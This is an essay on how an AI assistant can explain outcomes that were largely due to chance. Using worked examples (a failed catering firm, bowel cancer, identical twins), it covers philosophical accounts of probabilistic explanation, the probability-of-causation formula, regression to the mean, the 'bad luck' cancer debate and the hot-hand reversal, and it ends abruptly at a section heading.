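# How an AI assistant should answer when people ask for the cause of a chance event

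## What people want to know when they ask why a chance event happened

A chance event is an outcome that nobody, not even an expert, could have predicted with confidence from what was known beforehand. Many illnesses, business failures, accidents and early deaths are chance events. People still ask doctors, relatives, clergy and now AI assistants what caused them. The truthful answer is often that the event was mostly due to chance, but some ways of saying so are better than others, and it is easy to say something false instead.

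Suppose a woman who ran a catering firm asks an assistant, "Why did my venture fail?" Her largest client merged with a competitor and cancelled its contracts, and her cash ran out eleven weeks later. The assistant might reply that she grew too fast. Nothing in her message suggests that, so this is an invented cause, meaning a specific cause that someone offers for an outcome without evidence that it made the difference. Or the assistant might say only that businesses fail for all sorts of reasons. That is a non-answer, a reply that stops at "nobody can know" although the speaker could say something true and useful. The assistant could say that dependence on one client left the firm exposed and that hardly anyone outside that client's boardroom could have foreseen the merger. It could also give the base rate of closure for young catering firms, meaning how often that outcome occurs in a group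 of comparable cases. The assistant can also go wrong by calling the failure bad luck when it had a cause worth finding. If her accounts show that she lost money on every event, the merger only determined when the firm closed, and if she is told it was bad luck, she may charge the same prices at her next firm.

A man of 44 with bowel cancer asks, "Why did this happen to me?" An assistant that blames the stress of his divorce has invented a cause. One that says only that cancer is a mystery hasn't answered him, when it could have explained how such tumours arise and how common they are at his age. Saying "it was just chance" is a mistake if his mother and uncle both had the same cancer before fifty, because that pattern is a reason for genetic testing, and the result would matter to his children. Avoiding one of these errors makes another easier to commit. An assistant that never names a cause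 won't invent one, but it also can't help someone whose problem has a clear cause, such as a caterer whose prices are bad.

### The requests that one "why" can carry

The man with cancer may want to know how a tumour starts, in which case a plain account of how cells make errors when they copy their DNA would satisfy him. Or he may already know that and be asking a contrastive question, one of the form "why this rather than that?", such as "why me and not my sister?" He may want to know who is to blame (did he do this to himself, or did a doctor miss it?) or what to do next. He may also be asking whether the illness has a meaning, as part of some purpose or story, which a list of causes can't tell him.

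The caterer already knows the mechanism, which is that the money ran out. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Causal Explanation* (1986), counts "stale news" among the ways an explanation can disappoint, along with true information of a sort the listener doesn't want. His example is a car crash with an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and, further back, the upbringing that made the driver reckless. People who pick different items from this list as *the* cause may agree about what happened but disagree about which part of the history matters for their purpose, such as the part someone could repair or the part someone deserves blame for.

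Most people also have their own explanation of what caused the event, called an attribution, and they may want the assistant to confirm it or reassure them that it is wrong. *Towards a Greater Understanding of the Role of the Environment*, a review of qualitative studies of identical twins, describes families who attributed one twin's greater anxiety to bullying, to an appendicitis that left the child worrying about pain, or to not breathing at birth. Researchers have looked for such causes systematically, but *What clinicians should know about the contribution of modern behavioral genetics* describes three decades of work on why identical twins differ in psychiatric problems as having "largely come up empty-handed". The families may still be right about their own children, since a cause that mattered in one pair need not recur in the next, but there is no way to check this from a single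 pair.

### The Azande granary

The Azande of central Africa are a famous example of people who knew how an event happened and still asked why. The British anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard did fieldwork among them in the late 1920s. *The Notion of Witchcraft explains Unfortunate Events*, a chapter of his 1937 book on Zande witchcraft, describes how old granaries there sometimes collapse. The granaries are heavy structures of beams and clay, and people sit under them in the heat of the day. Every Zande knew that termites eat the supports, and why people had been sitting there. They asked why the granary fell while these particular people were beneath it.

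Evans-Pritchard thought this question has no answer, because two independent chains of causes had met. The Azande answered it with witchcraft. They compared the termites to the first spear to hit a hunted animal and called witchcraft the "second spear", because the hunter who lands the second spear shares the credit for the kill.

A boy who had cut his foot on a tree stump reasoned the same way. He agreed that the stump had grown there naturally. But he had watched for stumps as he always did, and his cuts normally healed fast, so he wanted to know why he had hit this one and why the cut had festered. Evans-Pritchard told him that he had been careless. By the definitions above, the anthropologist was the one who had invented a cause, because his only evidence of carelessness was the injury.

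Witchcraft also answered the questions of whom to blame and what to do. Evans-Pritchard observed in an earlier article, *Witchcraft* (1935), that it was the only one of the causes that permitted intervention, since it came from a person whom the victim's side could identify and confront. According to the Royal Anthropological Institute's teaching text *Philosophy as* (2023), "chance" or "luck" did not satisfy the Azande partly because it left "why me?" unanswered and gave them nothing to do about misfortune.

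They did not explain everything this way, though. They put down to incompetence any error in farming, hunting or craft that more knowledge or experience would have prevented, and they refused witchcraft as an excuse for lying or adultery. So they too separated failures with a findable fault from the rest. (Evans-Pritchard pieced the doctrine together from dozens of cases and said that no Zande would have stated it as he did, so some of its neatness is probably his.)

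People can feel drawn to ask this question without believing in witches. Evens recalls in *Witchcraft and selfcraft* that his teacher, the anthropologist Max Gluckman, once broke his dentures and asked why it had happened just then. Gluckman then asked why he would choose to answer "chance" rather than "witchcraft".

### What "chance" can mean

An assistant that answers "chance" could mean several things. It could mean that the outcome had causes, but they were too many or too fine for anyone to measure in time to predict it. *Nonshared environment*, a paper on why siblings differ, argues for taking this possibility seriously for the differences that genes don't explain. It uses "random" to mean unpredictable, and it includes biological noise as well as accidents and illnesses, because even clones that grow up in identical environments turn out differently.

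In other cases researchers know that something causes an outcome across a group but cannot tell whether it caused the outcome in a particular person. Asbestos and smoking both cause lung cancer. If a retired shipyard worker who smoked has lung cancer, the cause may be the asbestos, the cigarettes, both or neither, and his doctors can usually tell him only how much each exposure raised his risk. Epidemiologists have formulas that convert such figures into a probability that an exposure caused his cancer, but they still do not know what happened in his lungs.

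Some events put down to chance have causes that nobody has found yet. *Genetic and Epigenetic Mechanisms Underlying Phenotypic Discordance in Monochorionic Monozygotic Twins* reviews cases of identical twins who shared a placenta but differed in health. Some research teams traced the difference to a chromosome error that arose after conception and affected the two embryos unequally. Other teams sequenced both twins and found no difference in the parts of the genome that code for proteins. *Whole Genome Sequencing of Discordant Monozygotic Twins Reveals Regulatory Variants* reports candidate variants in pairs where only one twin has a cleft lip or palate, but the researchers still have to show that any of these variants contributed to the cleft. A doctor who told those parents "it was chance" might have been right, or might have spoken before the cause was found.

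It is often impossible to tell an undiscovered cause from an unpredictable one. In *Epidemiology, epigenetics and the 'Gloomy Prospect'*, Davey Smith notes how readily people assume that causes remain undiscovered even for well-understood conditions such as lung cancer and heart disease, and points to evidence that largely chance events help determine who falls ill. It is therefore safer to say "no one has found a cause" than "there was no cause". Choosing between them is a matter of calibration, which means matching stated confidence to how often the statements prove true. If an assistant calls a hundred proposed causes 80% likely, about eighty should be right. This is harder to check for causes than for weather forecasts, because most people never learn for certain why, for example, their company failed.

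A stricter kind of chance is physical. *The Enigma of Finnish and Sardinian Type 1 Diabetes Incidence* defines a system as stochastic when even a complete description of its state and conditions determines only how likely each outcome is. The outcomes of such a system seem the best candidates for events that can't be explained.

### Explaining what happened by chance

Philosophers of science have mostly concluded that a chance event can still be explained. Peter Railton's *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation* (1978) uses the example of a single uranium-238 nucleus that emits an alpha particle. Quantum theory describes the mechanism, in which the particle tunnels through an energy barrier that classical physics would not let it cross. The theory implies a law that any such nucleus, if not exposed to outside radiation, has a probability of 1 − e^(−λt) of decaying within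 a time t, where λ is a constant for that kind of atom. This nucleus met those conditions, so it had that probability of decaying. Railton then adds, in parentheses, that it did decay. The mean life of uranium-238 is about 6.5 billion years, so the probability of decay in any one year is roughly one in 6.5 billion. That low probability does not weaken the explanation, which consists of the mechanism, the probability and the fact that the decay occurred. In Railton's view, there is nothing further to know.

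Carl Hempel held that an explanation must show that the event was to be expected. Railton argues against this with the example of a random wheel that has 99 red stops and one black. It would be odd if we could explain why the wheel stopped on red but not why it stopped on black, since the same wheel produces both results.

Full explanations of this kind are rare outside physics, and people manage with less. Railton (1981), in *Probability, Explanation, and Information*, treats explanation as a matter of degree, so a short reply explains to the extent that it lets the listener reconstruct part of the full account. In his example, someone asks why one lobster is blue and is told that it is a very rare random mutation. That reply explains much more than "it was chance" because it names the process and gives a rough idea of the odds.

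Philosophers disagree about what the probability itself contributes to an explanation. Hicks and Wilson (2021) argue in *How chance explains* that the set-up explains the outcome, while the chance explains only why the set-up can do so. They also hold that such an explanation is always partial and that no further fact would complete it. If they are right, the caterer's firm failed because it had one big client and eleven weeks of cash. The closure rate alone doesn't explain the failure, but she can use it to judge how strong that explanation is.

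Lewis holds that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history. A chance event has such a history, so we can answer a plain "why did it happen?" To answer a contrastive question, "why this rather than that?", we need a cause that would not also have been part of the history of the alternative. Lewis's example is that he visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford or Uppsala, because Monash University in Melbourne invited him. His liking for good philosophy and plenty of trains was also among the causes, but it would have been among them wherever he went, so it doesn't answer the question. A truly random process has no cause like the invitation, since everything that led up to the actual outcome would equally have led up to the other one. Lewis concludes that the contrastive question then has no positive answer, whatever the odds were.

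Hitchcock (1999), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism*, rejects the split as an untenable compromise and argues that anyone who can explain chance events can also explain contrasts between them. Sober, in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*, takes a middle position, arguing that a cause explains why one thing happened rather than another only if it made the first more probable than the second. On the other side, Percival (1999), in *The Explanation of Chance Events*, argues that a chance event can have a real explanation and still, in a sense, happen for no reason.

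### A coin and a disease

The push of the thumb and the height of the throw probably settle how a coin lands. If so, the toss involves no physical chance, and Railton's 1978 model does not apply to it. He accepted that the same holds for gambling devices, actuarial tables and weather forecasts. That would be a large gap, because much of what people call luck is probably more like a coin toss than like uranium decay. In his 1981 paper he fills part of the gap by arguing that statistics can still inform us about a deterministic process, because they show which results persist when the starting conditions vary. His example is a gas that drifts towards equilibrium from almost any arrangement of its molecules. Similarly, roughly half of all coin tosses come up heads, whoever is tossing. Emery, in *Chance, Possibility, and Explanation*, goes further and counts probabilities that explain frequencies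 in this way as real chances, even under deterministic laws.

Lewis's argument also changes when the coin is an ordinary one, because "Why heads rather than tails?" then has an answer, some detail of the thumb's push, though nobody is in a position to give it. It would be false to tell the person who lost the toss that there was no reason, but one can say that nobody could have known it beforehand and nobody can find it out now. If the coin is physically random but heavily weighted towards heads, Sober would cite the weighting to explain why it landed heads rather than tails, and Lewis would not.

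Sober discusses a disease example that philosophers have used for decades. Jones has paresis, a brain disease that only people with late-stage syphilis can get and that only a minority of them do get. Smith does not have it. If Jones had syphilis and Smith never did, "why Jones rather than Smith?" has a good answer, even though Jones would probably have escaped paresis too. If both men had late-stage syphilis and nothing known set them apart, Sober's condition fails, because the infection made paresis equally probable for each. Jones's paresis can still be explained in Railton's way, by describing how the infection damages the brain and adding that it does so in a minority of cases, including his.

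Identical twins come close to this second version in real life. Healio (2016) reported on a study of 203,691 twins in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden, in which the cumulative incidence of cancer was 32%. According to MDedge, the risk was 14 percentage points higher for someone whose identical twin had cancer, which makes it about 46%. Shared genes and a shared childhood therefore partly explain why either twin fell ill, but they cannot explain why only one did. If only one twin smoked, that may be part of the answer. If researchers know of no such difference, an honest assistant has to say so when asked "why me and not my twin?"

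Such a reply can still be informative. Lewis points out that "just coincidence" tells someone who suspects a plot that no plot was among the causes. Similarly, the man who suspects that his divorce caused his bowel cancer can learn, if the evidence supports it, that nothing known connects the two. Lewis thinks that telling people the cause they hope to hear, when it is false, has no merit at all, not even one to weigh against the falsehood.

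## Working out how much of an outcome was chance

The man who wonders what caused his bowel cancer may also ask about something that does raise the risk, such as the bacon he has eaten every morning for twenty years. Researchers express the increase in risk as a relative risk (RR), which is how often an illness occurs in people with an exposure divided by how often it occurs in similar people without it. Suppose the RR for his diet is 1.2. But he wants to know the probability of causation, which is the probability that the exposure was needed for the outcome in his case. The usual formula is (RR − 1)/RR.

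If 50 in 1,000 people who eat no bacon get bowel cancer, a relative risk (RR) of 1.2 means that 60 in 1,000 daily bacon eaters do. Ten of those 60 cases are extra, so the probability of causation is one in six, or about 17%. For heavy smoking and lung cancer, the RR is around 20. If 10 in 1,000 non-smokers get lung cancer, 200 in 1,000 heavy smokers do, and 190 of those 200 cases are extra, so the probability of causation is 95%. An assistant can therefore tell a heavy smoker with lung cancer that smoking very probably caused it. It has no grounds for telling a daily bacon eater with bowel cancer that bacon caused it, but saying that bacon probably didn't cause it is also slightly stronger than the formula allows.

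### From a group's risk to one person's case

The formula makes sense only if the RR reflects cause and effect. If people who eat bacon daily drink more alcohol than others, some of the ten extra cases may be due to alcohol. The man must also resemble the people in the studies. Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, warn against treating such figures as biological constants. They give the example of the gene for phenylketonuria, which causes severe intellectual disability only in people whose diet contains enough of the amino acid phenylalanine. In a population that ate very little phenylalanine, almost none of the disability would be due to the gene.

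Even with a perfect study, the formula gives only a minimum. *The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) shows this with a large trial in which 12% of people with a headache recover without aspirin and 30% recover with it. Ann took aspirin and recovered. The formula gives 18/30, or 60%, as the probability that the aspirin caused her recovery. But aspirin might help some people and prevent others from recovering. At the extreme, none of the 12% who recover untreated would have recovered with aspirin, so aspirin caused every recovery among the people who took it. The trial results would be the same either way, because nobody can observe one headache both with and without treatment. The probability therefore lies between 60% and 100%, and it is exactly 60% only if aspirin never prevents a recovery.

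By the same reasoning, the bacon figure lies between 17% and 100%. The top of that range is absurd, since bacon would have to protect everyone who was otherwise going to get the disease while giving it to sixty other people. We need knowledge of biology to rule this out, because the count of cases can't. Lawyers often argue that an RR above two proves causation on the balance of probabilities, because it puts the minimum above 50%. But *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smokers with lung cancer, points out that an RR below two leaves open whether causation is more likely than not, so other evidence has to settle the matter.

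More data can narrow the range, sometimes to a single value. Dawid and colleagues add to the aspirin trial an imaginary survey of people like Ann who chose for themselves whether to take aspirin. Of everyone surveyed, 12% went without it and recovered. The trial showed that only 12% of people would recover without aspirin, so this group must include everyone surveyed who would. Nobody who took aspirin would therefore have recovered without it, so the probability that it cured Ann's headache is 100%.

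Greenland and Robins raise a different objection, which holds even if the exposure never protects anyone. They imagine a group of former soldiers exposed to radiation by a nuclear weapons test. Within twenty years 24 of them develop leukaemia, whereas 18 would have without the radiation. The excess fraction, meaning the share of cases that would not have occurred in that period without the exposure, is 6/24, or 25%. The radiation may have caused mutations in six men and done nothing to the rest, in which case it caused a quarter of the cases. Or it may have brought every leukaemia forward by five years. Without it, the six cases from the last five years of the study would have occurred after the study ended, and the other 18 would have occurred later in the study. The radiation would then have played a part in all 24 cases. Both possibilities produce the same counts, so a larger study would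 not distinguish them.

They also give a case where an exposure halves everyone's remaining life. If death rates are constant over time, the exposed group's death rate is exactly double, so the formula gives 50%, even though the exposure shortened every life. *Causal models in epidemiology* concludes that the standard methods generally underestimate the share of cases that an exposure helped to cause, by an unknown amount. Whether this matters depends on the question. According to *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, courts count an exposure as a cause if the event would otherwise have happened later or not at all. A man who has cancer at 44 would probably also count an exposure as a cause if he would otherwise have got the same cancer at 74.

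An outcome can also have several causes that were each needed. Dawid and colleagues describe Ted, who smoked for twenty years beside a busy main road and has lung cancer. "Smoking caused it" and "air pollution caused it" may both be true, so their probabilities can add up to more than 100%. They recommend calling smoking "a cause" of Ted's cancer rather than "the cause". The same applies to the retired shipyard worker who smoked, because asbestos and smoking interact. Greenland and Robins note that among people exposed to both, the shares of lung cancer attributable to each add up to more than 100%. An assistant that gives him a figure of 60% for one exposure should not present the remaining 40% as the share due to the other exposure or to chance.

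### Learning from one failure

Nobody has a relative risk for the caterer's decision to depend on one large client, but she can still ask how strongly her firm's failure suggests that her plan was weak. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of firms with sound plans fail and 90% of firms with weak plans do, and that before the failure she thought her plan equally likely to be either. Out of 100 firms with each kind of plan, 80 with sound plans and 90 with weak ones would fail, so 90 of the 170 failed firms, or 53%, had weak plans. The failure should therefore raise her estimate that her plan was weak only slightly, from 50% to 53%. Treating it as proof of a bad plan would be outcome bias, which means judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what she knew when she made it.

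She would have learned more from a success. On the same figures, 20 sound plans and 10 weak ones succeed, so a firm that succeeds has a 67% chance of having had a sound plan. She would need to see six independent failures in a row to be equally confident that the plan was weak. This difference arises because the figures assume that most sound plans fail, and it disappears where sound work rarely fails. For example, if 1% of well-designed footbridges and 30% of badly designed ones collapse in their first decade, a collapse is strong evidence of bad design.

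The details of a failure are often much better evidence of its cause than the fact that it happened. Suppose that 10% of the failed firms with sound plans had lost money on every event they catered, compared with 60% of those with weak plans. Of the 170 failed firms above, that would be 8 with sound plans and 54 with weak ones. If the caterer's accounts show that she also lost money on every event, the probability that her plan was weak rises to 54/62, or 87%. An assistant that has heard only about the merger from her should ask about her prices and margins before it calls the failure bad luck.

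Gompers, Kovner and colleagues (2010) provide some evidence of how much one can infer about a founder from a failure. In *Performance persistence in entrepreneurship*, they studied 8,753 founders of American companies backed by venture capital (money from funds that invest in young firms). They counted a company as a success if it had gone public or filed to do so by the end of 2007. After adjusting for industry, year, location and the investors' experience, they predicted success rates of 30.3% for founders who had succeeded before, 21.8% for those who had failed before and 20.9% for first-timers. On these estimates, founders who had failed did about as well as first-timers, and most founders who had succeeded before did not succeed the next time.

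Failure may still be evidence of lower ability. The failed founders in the study had all persuaded investors to back them again, and investors presumably turned away many founders whom they blamed for the first failure. The founders may also have learned something from failing, which would hide any lower ability. (*Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship and Venture Capital*, a 2010 online summary by Lerner, one of the same researchers, gives different figures of 20% for founders who had failed and 18% for first-timers.) Going public is also an unusual standard of success, by which nearly every catering business would count as a failure. Results for founders in general are more mixed. *A Market for Lemons* (2017) cites studies of broader samples, some of which found success after an earlier failure and some the reverse.

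Gompers and colleagues think the gap between 30% and 21% is partly due to skill. They separate choosing a good moment from running a company well. Of the computer companies founded in 1983, 52% eventually went public, compared with 18% of those founded in 1985. Founders who had started one company in a good industry and year were more likely to do so again, which suggests that some of them could recognize a good moment and were not just lucky. Their later companies also outperformed others in the same industry and year. Gompers and colleagues suggest that good engineers and customers are more willing to commit to someone with a record of success. If so, a founder whose first success was pure luck would still have better chances the second time.

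### Regression to the mean

When results come with numbers attached, there is a simple way to estimate how much of a result will last:

estimated skill = average + reliability × (result − average)

Reliability here is the share of the variation between results that comes from lasting differences between the people or firms, rather than from things that change between occasions. If nothing else affects the results, it equals the correlation between one period's results and the next period's. Suppose the branches of a restaurant chain grow by 4% a year on average, and the correlation between a branch's growth in one year and the next is 0.3. For a branch that grew by 24%, the best estimate of underlying growth is 4 + 0.3 × 20, or 10%. For a branch that shrank by 16%, it is 4 + 0.3 × (−20), or −2%. The first branch's manager should expect slower growth the next year, and the second's should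 expect a smaller decline, even if neither changes anything.

This return towards the average is called regression to the mean, and people often invent causes for it. If head office had sent a consultant to the shrinking branch, growth would probably have gone from −16% to around −2% and the consultant would have got the credit. Denrell, Fang and Liu (2015), in *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences*, note that any intervention after an unusually bad period will tend to coincide with an improvement. Similarly, after a very good year, a new manager may get the blame for a decline that was likely anyway.

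Reliability grows with the number of results. With a correlation of 0.3 from year to year, the reliability of a five-year average is about 0.68, if each year's luck is independent. The estimate for a branch that averaged 24% over five years would be 4 + 0.68 × 20, or nearly 18%. An assistant should therefore give a founder's ten-year record much more weight than her last quarter.

The part of a result that doesn't last can still have an identifiable cause. If the council closed the road outside the shrinking branch for six months, that explains the bad year, but the formula would still count it as noise because it won't happen again next year. So a low reliability is a reason to doubt explanations based on someone's lasting talent or incompetence, but it leaves open whether there was another identifiable cause.

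The assumption that luck is independent each year can also be wrong. In many businesses, money or reputation gained through luck carries over, and the next year's luck adds to it. Denrell and colleagues describe a total that starts at zero and accumulates random gains and losses over ten periods. The most likely outcomes are that it stays above zero throughout or below zero throughout, and one or the other happens about 35% of the time. The even split that people tend to expect, with about five periods above zero and five below, is the least likely outcome, at about 6%. One of two identical firms could therefore easily stay ahead for a whole decade by chance, and observers would surely attribute its lead to something else.

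Denrell and colleagues use models like this to explain facts about business that people usually put down to strategy or learning. The risk that a firm closes tends to rise in its early years and then fall. The same curve appears in a model where every firm starts with the same capital, gains or loses at random, and closes if its capital falls to a set limit, so the later fall in risk need not mean that the survivors have learned how to run a business. Unlucky firms take a while to reach the limit, and most of the firms left after that are well above it. In another model, someone repeatedly draws a ball from an urn that starts with one red and one black ball, and puts it back along with another of the same colour. The share of red balls eventually settles down, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between none and all. Similarly, the founders who succeeded once attract better staff,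 which makes further success more likely.

A model like this shows that luck alone could produce the pattern, but not that it did. Denrell and colleagues also cite evidence that known factors explain only a small part of the variation in firms' growth, and they conclude that studying fast-growing firms won't teach us much about how to grow. They accept that one could often reconstruct the events behind a particular firm's growth afterwards. The caterer can trace her failure to a merger even if that merger is the kind of event they model as random.

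### The "bad luck" cancer papers

People easily mistake the share of variation in a group that is due to luck for the share of each result, or of all cases, that is due to luck. This mistake was central to a famous dispute about cancer. In *Variation in cancer risk among tissues can be explained by the number of stem cell divisions* (2015), Cristian Tomasetti and Bert Vogelstein asked why cancer is so much more common in some tissues than in others, such as in the large bowel than in the small bowel. For 31 types of cancer, they compared the lifetime risk in the United States with an estimate of how many times the tissue's stem cells divide in a lifetime, since each division can introduce errors in copying DNA. The correlation on logarithmic scales was about 0.8. Its square is about 0.65, so the number of divisions accounted for roughly two-thirds of the variation between tissues. Tomasetti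 and Vogelstein called this part "bad luck", and journalists soon reported that two-thirds of cancers were due to bad luck.

The correlation between cell divisions and cancer risk across tissues puts no limit on how many cases are preventable. Suppose a pollutant spread everywhere and multiplied the risk of every cancer by five. By the formula for the probability of causation, at least 80% of cancers would then be due to the pollutant. But on a logarithmic scale all 31 points would move up by the same distance, so the correlation would stay the same, and cell divisions would still account for two-thirds of the variation between tissues. The correlation helps to explain why the large bowel gets more cancer than the small bowel, but it can't explain why one person gets bowel cancer and another doesn't.

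The International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, disagreed with the "bad luck" interpretation in a January 2015 statement, noting that the rates of many cancers differ greatly between countries and change over time. Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Substantial contribution of extrinsic risk factors to cancer development*, reanalysed the relation between cell divisions and cancer risk. They used the tissues with the least cancer for their number of divisions to estimate the risk from copying errors alone, and estimated that external factors contribute 70% to 90% of the lifetime risk for most common cancers. Their method counts all risk above that baseline as external, but tissues may also differ for internal reasons, such as how many mutations a cell needs before it becomes a cancer.

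Tomasetti and Vogelstein replied with Lu Li in *Stem cell divisions, somatic mutations, cancer etiology, and cancer prevention* (2017). They found a similar correlation across 69 countries, which addresses the objection that the United States might be unusual, although the pollutant example would apply equally to all 69. They also estimated that 66% of the mutations found in cancers came from copying errors, 29% from the environment and 5% from inheritance. The 66% is partly a remainder, because it includes mutations that they could not trace to a known exposure or inherited gene.

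This time they said explicitly that the share of mutations due to chance isn't the share of cases due to chance. A cancer usually needs several mutations. Suppose a smoker's tumour needed three, of which two were copying errors and one came from tobacco smoke. Two-thirds of the mutations were bad luck, but without the smoke there would have been no tumour. If every lung cancer were like this, all of them would be preventable. Ted's cancer could likewise have two causes that were each needed.

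Later studies complicate this account. *Somatic mutation landscapes at single-molecule resolution* (Abascal et al., 2021) found that human neurons, which don't divide, accumulate mutations throughout life at rates similar to those of dividing tissues. So a good part of the background mutation in our cells may not come from division. *Lung adenocarcinoma promotion by air pollutants* (Hill et al., 2023) found cancer-driving mutations in a substantial share of healthy lung samples, and evidence from people and mice that air pollution can make cells that already have such mutations grow into tumours. In such cases, the mutation may well have been bad luck while the pollution was still needed for the cancer to develop.

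An assistant can tell the man with bowel cancer that errors in copying DNA probably contributed, that these errors happen in everybody, and that they are part of why the large bowel is a common place for cancer. If it told him that two-thirds of cancers are bad luck, it would repeat the newspapers' mistake. It also can't tell him what share of his own cancer was luck, because the causes of a single case don't divide into shares.

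### A streak that researchers mistook for chance

Scientists can also be too ready to answer "chance". Basketball players and fans have long believed in the hot hand, the idea that a player who has just hit several shots is more likely than usual to hit the next. In 1985 the psychologists Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky analysed shooting records and found no sign of it. For three decades psychologists used belief in the hot hand as a standard example of people seeing patterns in random events. In *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?* (2018), Miller and Sanjurjo found a mistake in the method, and correcting it reversed the result.

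To work through the mistake, suppose you flip a fair coin three times, write down each flip that comes right after heads, and calculate what share of the flips you wrote down were heads. Two of the eight possible sequences (TTT and TTH) give you nothing to write down. The other six are equally likely.

| Sequence | Flips written down | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
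| HTH | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

The average of the last column is 5/12, or about 42%, although the coin is fair. Of the eight flips written down in the table, four are heads, as expected. The bias appears because each sequence counts equally in the average, however many flips it contributes. HHH, which contributes two heads, gets the same weight as HTT, which contributes one tail.

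The same thing happens when researchers calculate a percentage for each player and average the percentages. The bias shrinks as sequences get longer and grows with the length of the streak. For a player who always has a 50% chance and takes 100 shots, the expected share of hits right after five hits in a row is only 35%. Gilovich and his colleagues compared each player's shooting after streaks of hits and after streaks of misses, and expected no difference if there was no hot hand. But a player with no hot hand should appear to shoot worse after hits than after misses, so players who shot equally well after both were showing signs of a hot hand.

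When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for the bias, the original data showed significant streaks with large effects. The correction also reversed the results of two later replications, and other controlled shooting experiments found evidence of streaks too. Fans may still overestimate the hot hand or see it at the wrong moments, but the players who rejected the researchers' verdict were right that streaks exist. An assistant could make a mistake similar to the researchers' if a user reported a pattern and it replied that people see patterns in noise. Before giving that explanation, it would need a test that could have detected the pattern if it was real.

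### When to look for a cause

An assistant rarely has the data for a proper test, so it needs some rules of thumb for when "chance" is too quick an answer. Repetition is one of the best. If a shop has one burst pipe, that may be bad luck, but if it has three in a year, someone should check the water pressure. Suppose that 2% of shops have a fault that gives them a 50% chance of a burst in any year, while the others have a 2% chance. After one burst the probability of a fault is already about 34%, and after bursts in two years running it is about 93%. (These numbers are made up too, but the jump is typical when the fault makes the event much more likely.)

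Repetition can also mislead people who have already decided what the cause is. In 1999 an English court convicted Sally Clark of murdering her two baby sons. The paediatrician Roy Meadow had testified that the chance of two unexplained cot deaths in a family like hers was one in 73 million. He got this by squaring the figure for one death, about one in 8,500. Squaring is valid only if the deaths are independent, and an inherited condition or something in the home could make a second death much more likely after a first. Meadow's calculation also left out how rare double murder is. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in 2003. The second death was a good reason to look for a cause, including a medical one, but the calculation made it look like evidence of guilt.

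A cluster of cases in one place or time may be due to chance even when it looks alarming. If 1,000 towns each expect two cases of a rare cancer in a decade, four or five of them will probably have seven or more by chance alone. The residents will notice, and most of the time there will be no shared cause to find. An assistant that hears from one of them can explain this, but it should also ask whether the cases are the same kind of cancer and whether the patients shared a workplace or water supply. If several patients had the same unusual tumour and had all worked in one factory, chance would be a much less convincing explanation.

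A broken safeguard deserves attention even if the original event was chance. If lightning starts a fire and the smoke alarm has no battery, nobody could have predicted the lightning, but the alarm is still worth fixing. Similarly, if a hospital gave a patient a drug without checking for allergies, the probability that the missing check affected the outcome (the probability of causation) may be uncertain. The hospital still has reason to fix the check, because the next patient will depend on it.

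Finally, the assistant should consider whether a test is available and what someone could do with the result. Suppose the family history of the man with bowel cancer gives him a 30% chance of carrying an inherited mutation. He probably doesn't carry one, but the mutations behind the common inherited forms of bowel cancer pass to about half of a carrier's children, so each of his children would have a 15% chance of carrying it. Doctors can offer carriers earlier and more frequent screening, and a blood test is a small burden compared with missing that chance. The caterer could spend an afternoon going through her accounts, which is well worth it if she is thinking of opening another firm.

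## Why people find causes for chance events

Few people make calculations like these before they settle on a cause. When something bad or surprising happens, they look for an explanation, and a few quickly come to mind. They accept one, often on slight evidence, and soon feel that anyone could have seen the event coming. Psychologists have studied each of these stages, although some of their best-known experiments have not held up well.

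The American psychologist Bernard Weiner reviewed studies of unprompted explanations in 1985, including explanations in newspaper sports pages and shareholder reports. He concluded that people look for causes mainly when an outcome surprises them or when they fail to reach a goal. The caterer's failure was both a surprise and a missed goal. If her largest client had not merged that year, she probably would not have asked why, although that would also have been luck.

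### How people sort causes

Harold Kelley, one of the founders of attribution theory (the study of how people explain events), proposed in 1967 that people explain an effect by looking for something that is present when it occurs and absent when it doesn't. His covariation model uses three comparisons. Suppose a customer complains about the caterer's food. Consensus is high if the caterer's other customers complain too. Distinctiveness is high if this customer doesn't complain about other caterers. Consistency is high if this customer complains every time.

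Suppose a customer complains about a caterer. If the customer complains every time, the caterer's other customers complain too, and this customer doesn't complain about other caterers, the cause is probably the caterer's cooking. If the customer complains every time about every caterer, and nobody else complains about this one, the cause is probably the customer. If the customer has complained at only one event in ten, the cause was probably something about that evening. Kelley's scheme puts chance in this last category.

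In the model, people reason like scientists, but real people fall short of this. According to Simply Psychology's *Attribution Theory*, a textbook summary, they make least use of consensus, the comparison closest to a base rate. That matters most for events that happen only once. With a bankruptcy or a cancer, the person has no earlier occasions for comparison, so other people's cases are the main evidence. Someone who ignores those cases must rely mostly on what sounds plausible.

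Weiner classified causes by locus (whether the cause lies inside or outside the person), stability (whether it will last) and controllability (whether anyone could have changed it).

| Explanation | Locus | Stability | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It was bad luck" | External | Unstable | Uncontrollable |
| "I was careless" | Internal | Unstable | Controllable |
| "I'm a careless person" | Internal | Stable | Debatable |
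| "I'm an unlucky person" | Internal | Stable | Uncontrollable |

"It was bad luck" and "I was careless" are both unstable explanations, so neither is a reason to expect the same result next time, even though they seem like opposites. The last two explanations do give a reason to expect the same result, though their wording is only slightly different.

Many people think of luck as something they have. *Deployment of Personal Luck*, a study of 50 people, found that having a choice in a game of chance made participants feel both luckier and more likely to win. So someone who is told "you were unlucky" may take it as a remark about themselves, when the speaker meant only that the bad outcome happened by chance.

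### Which causes come to mind

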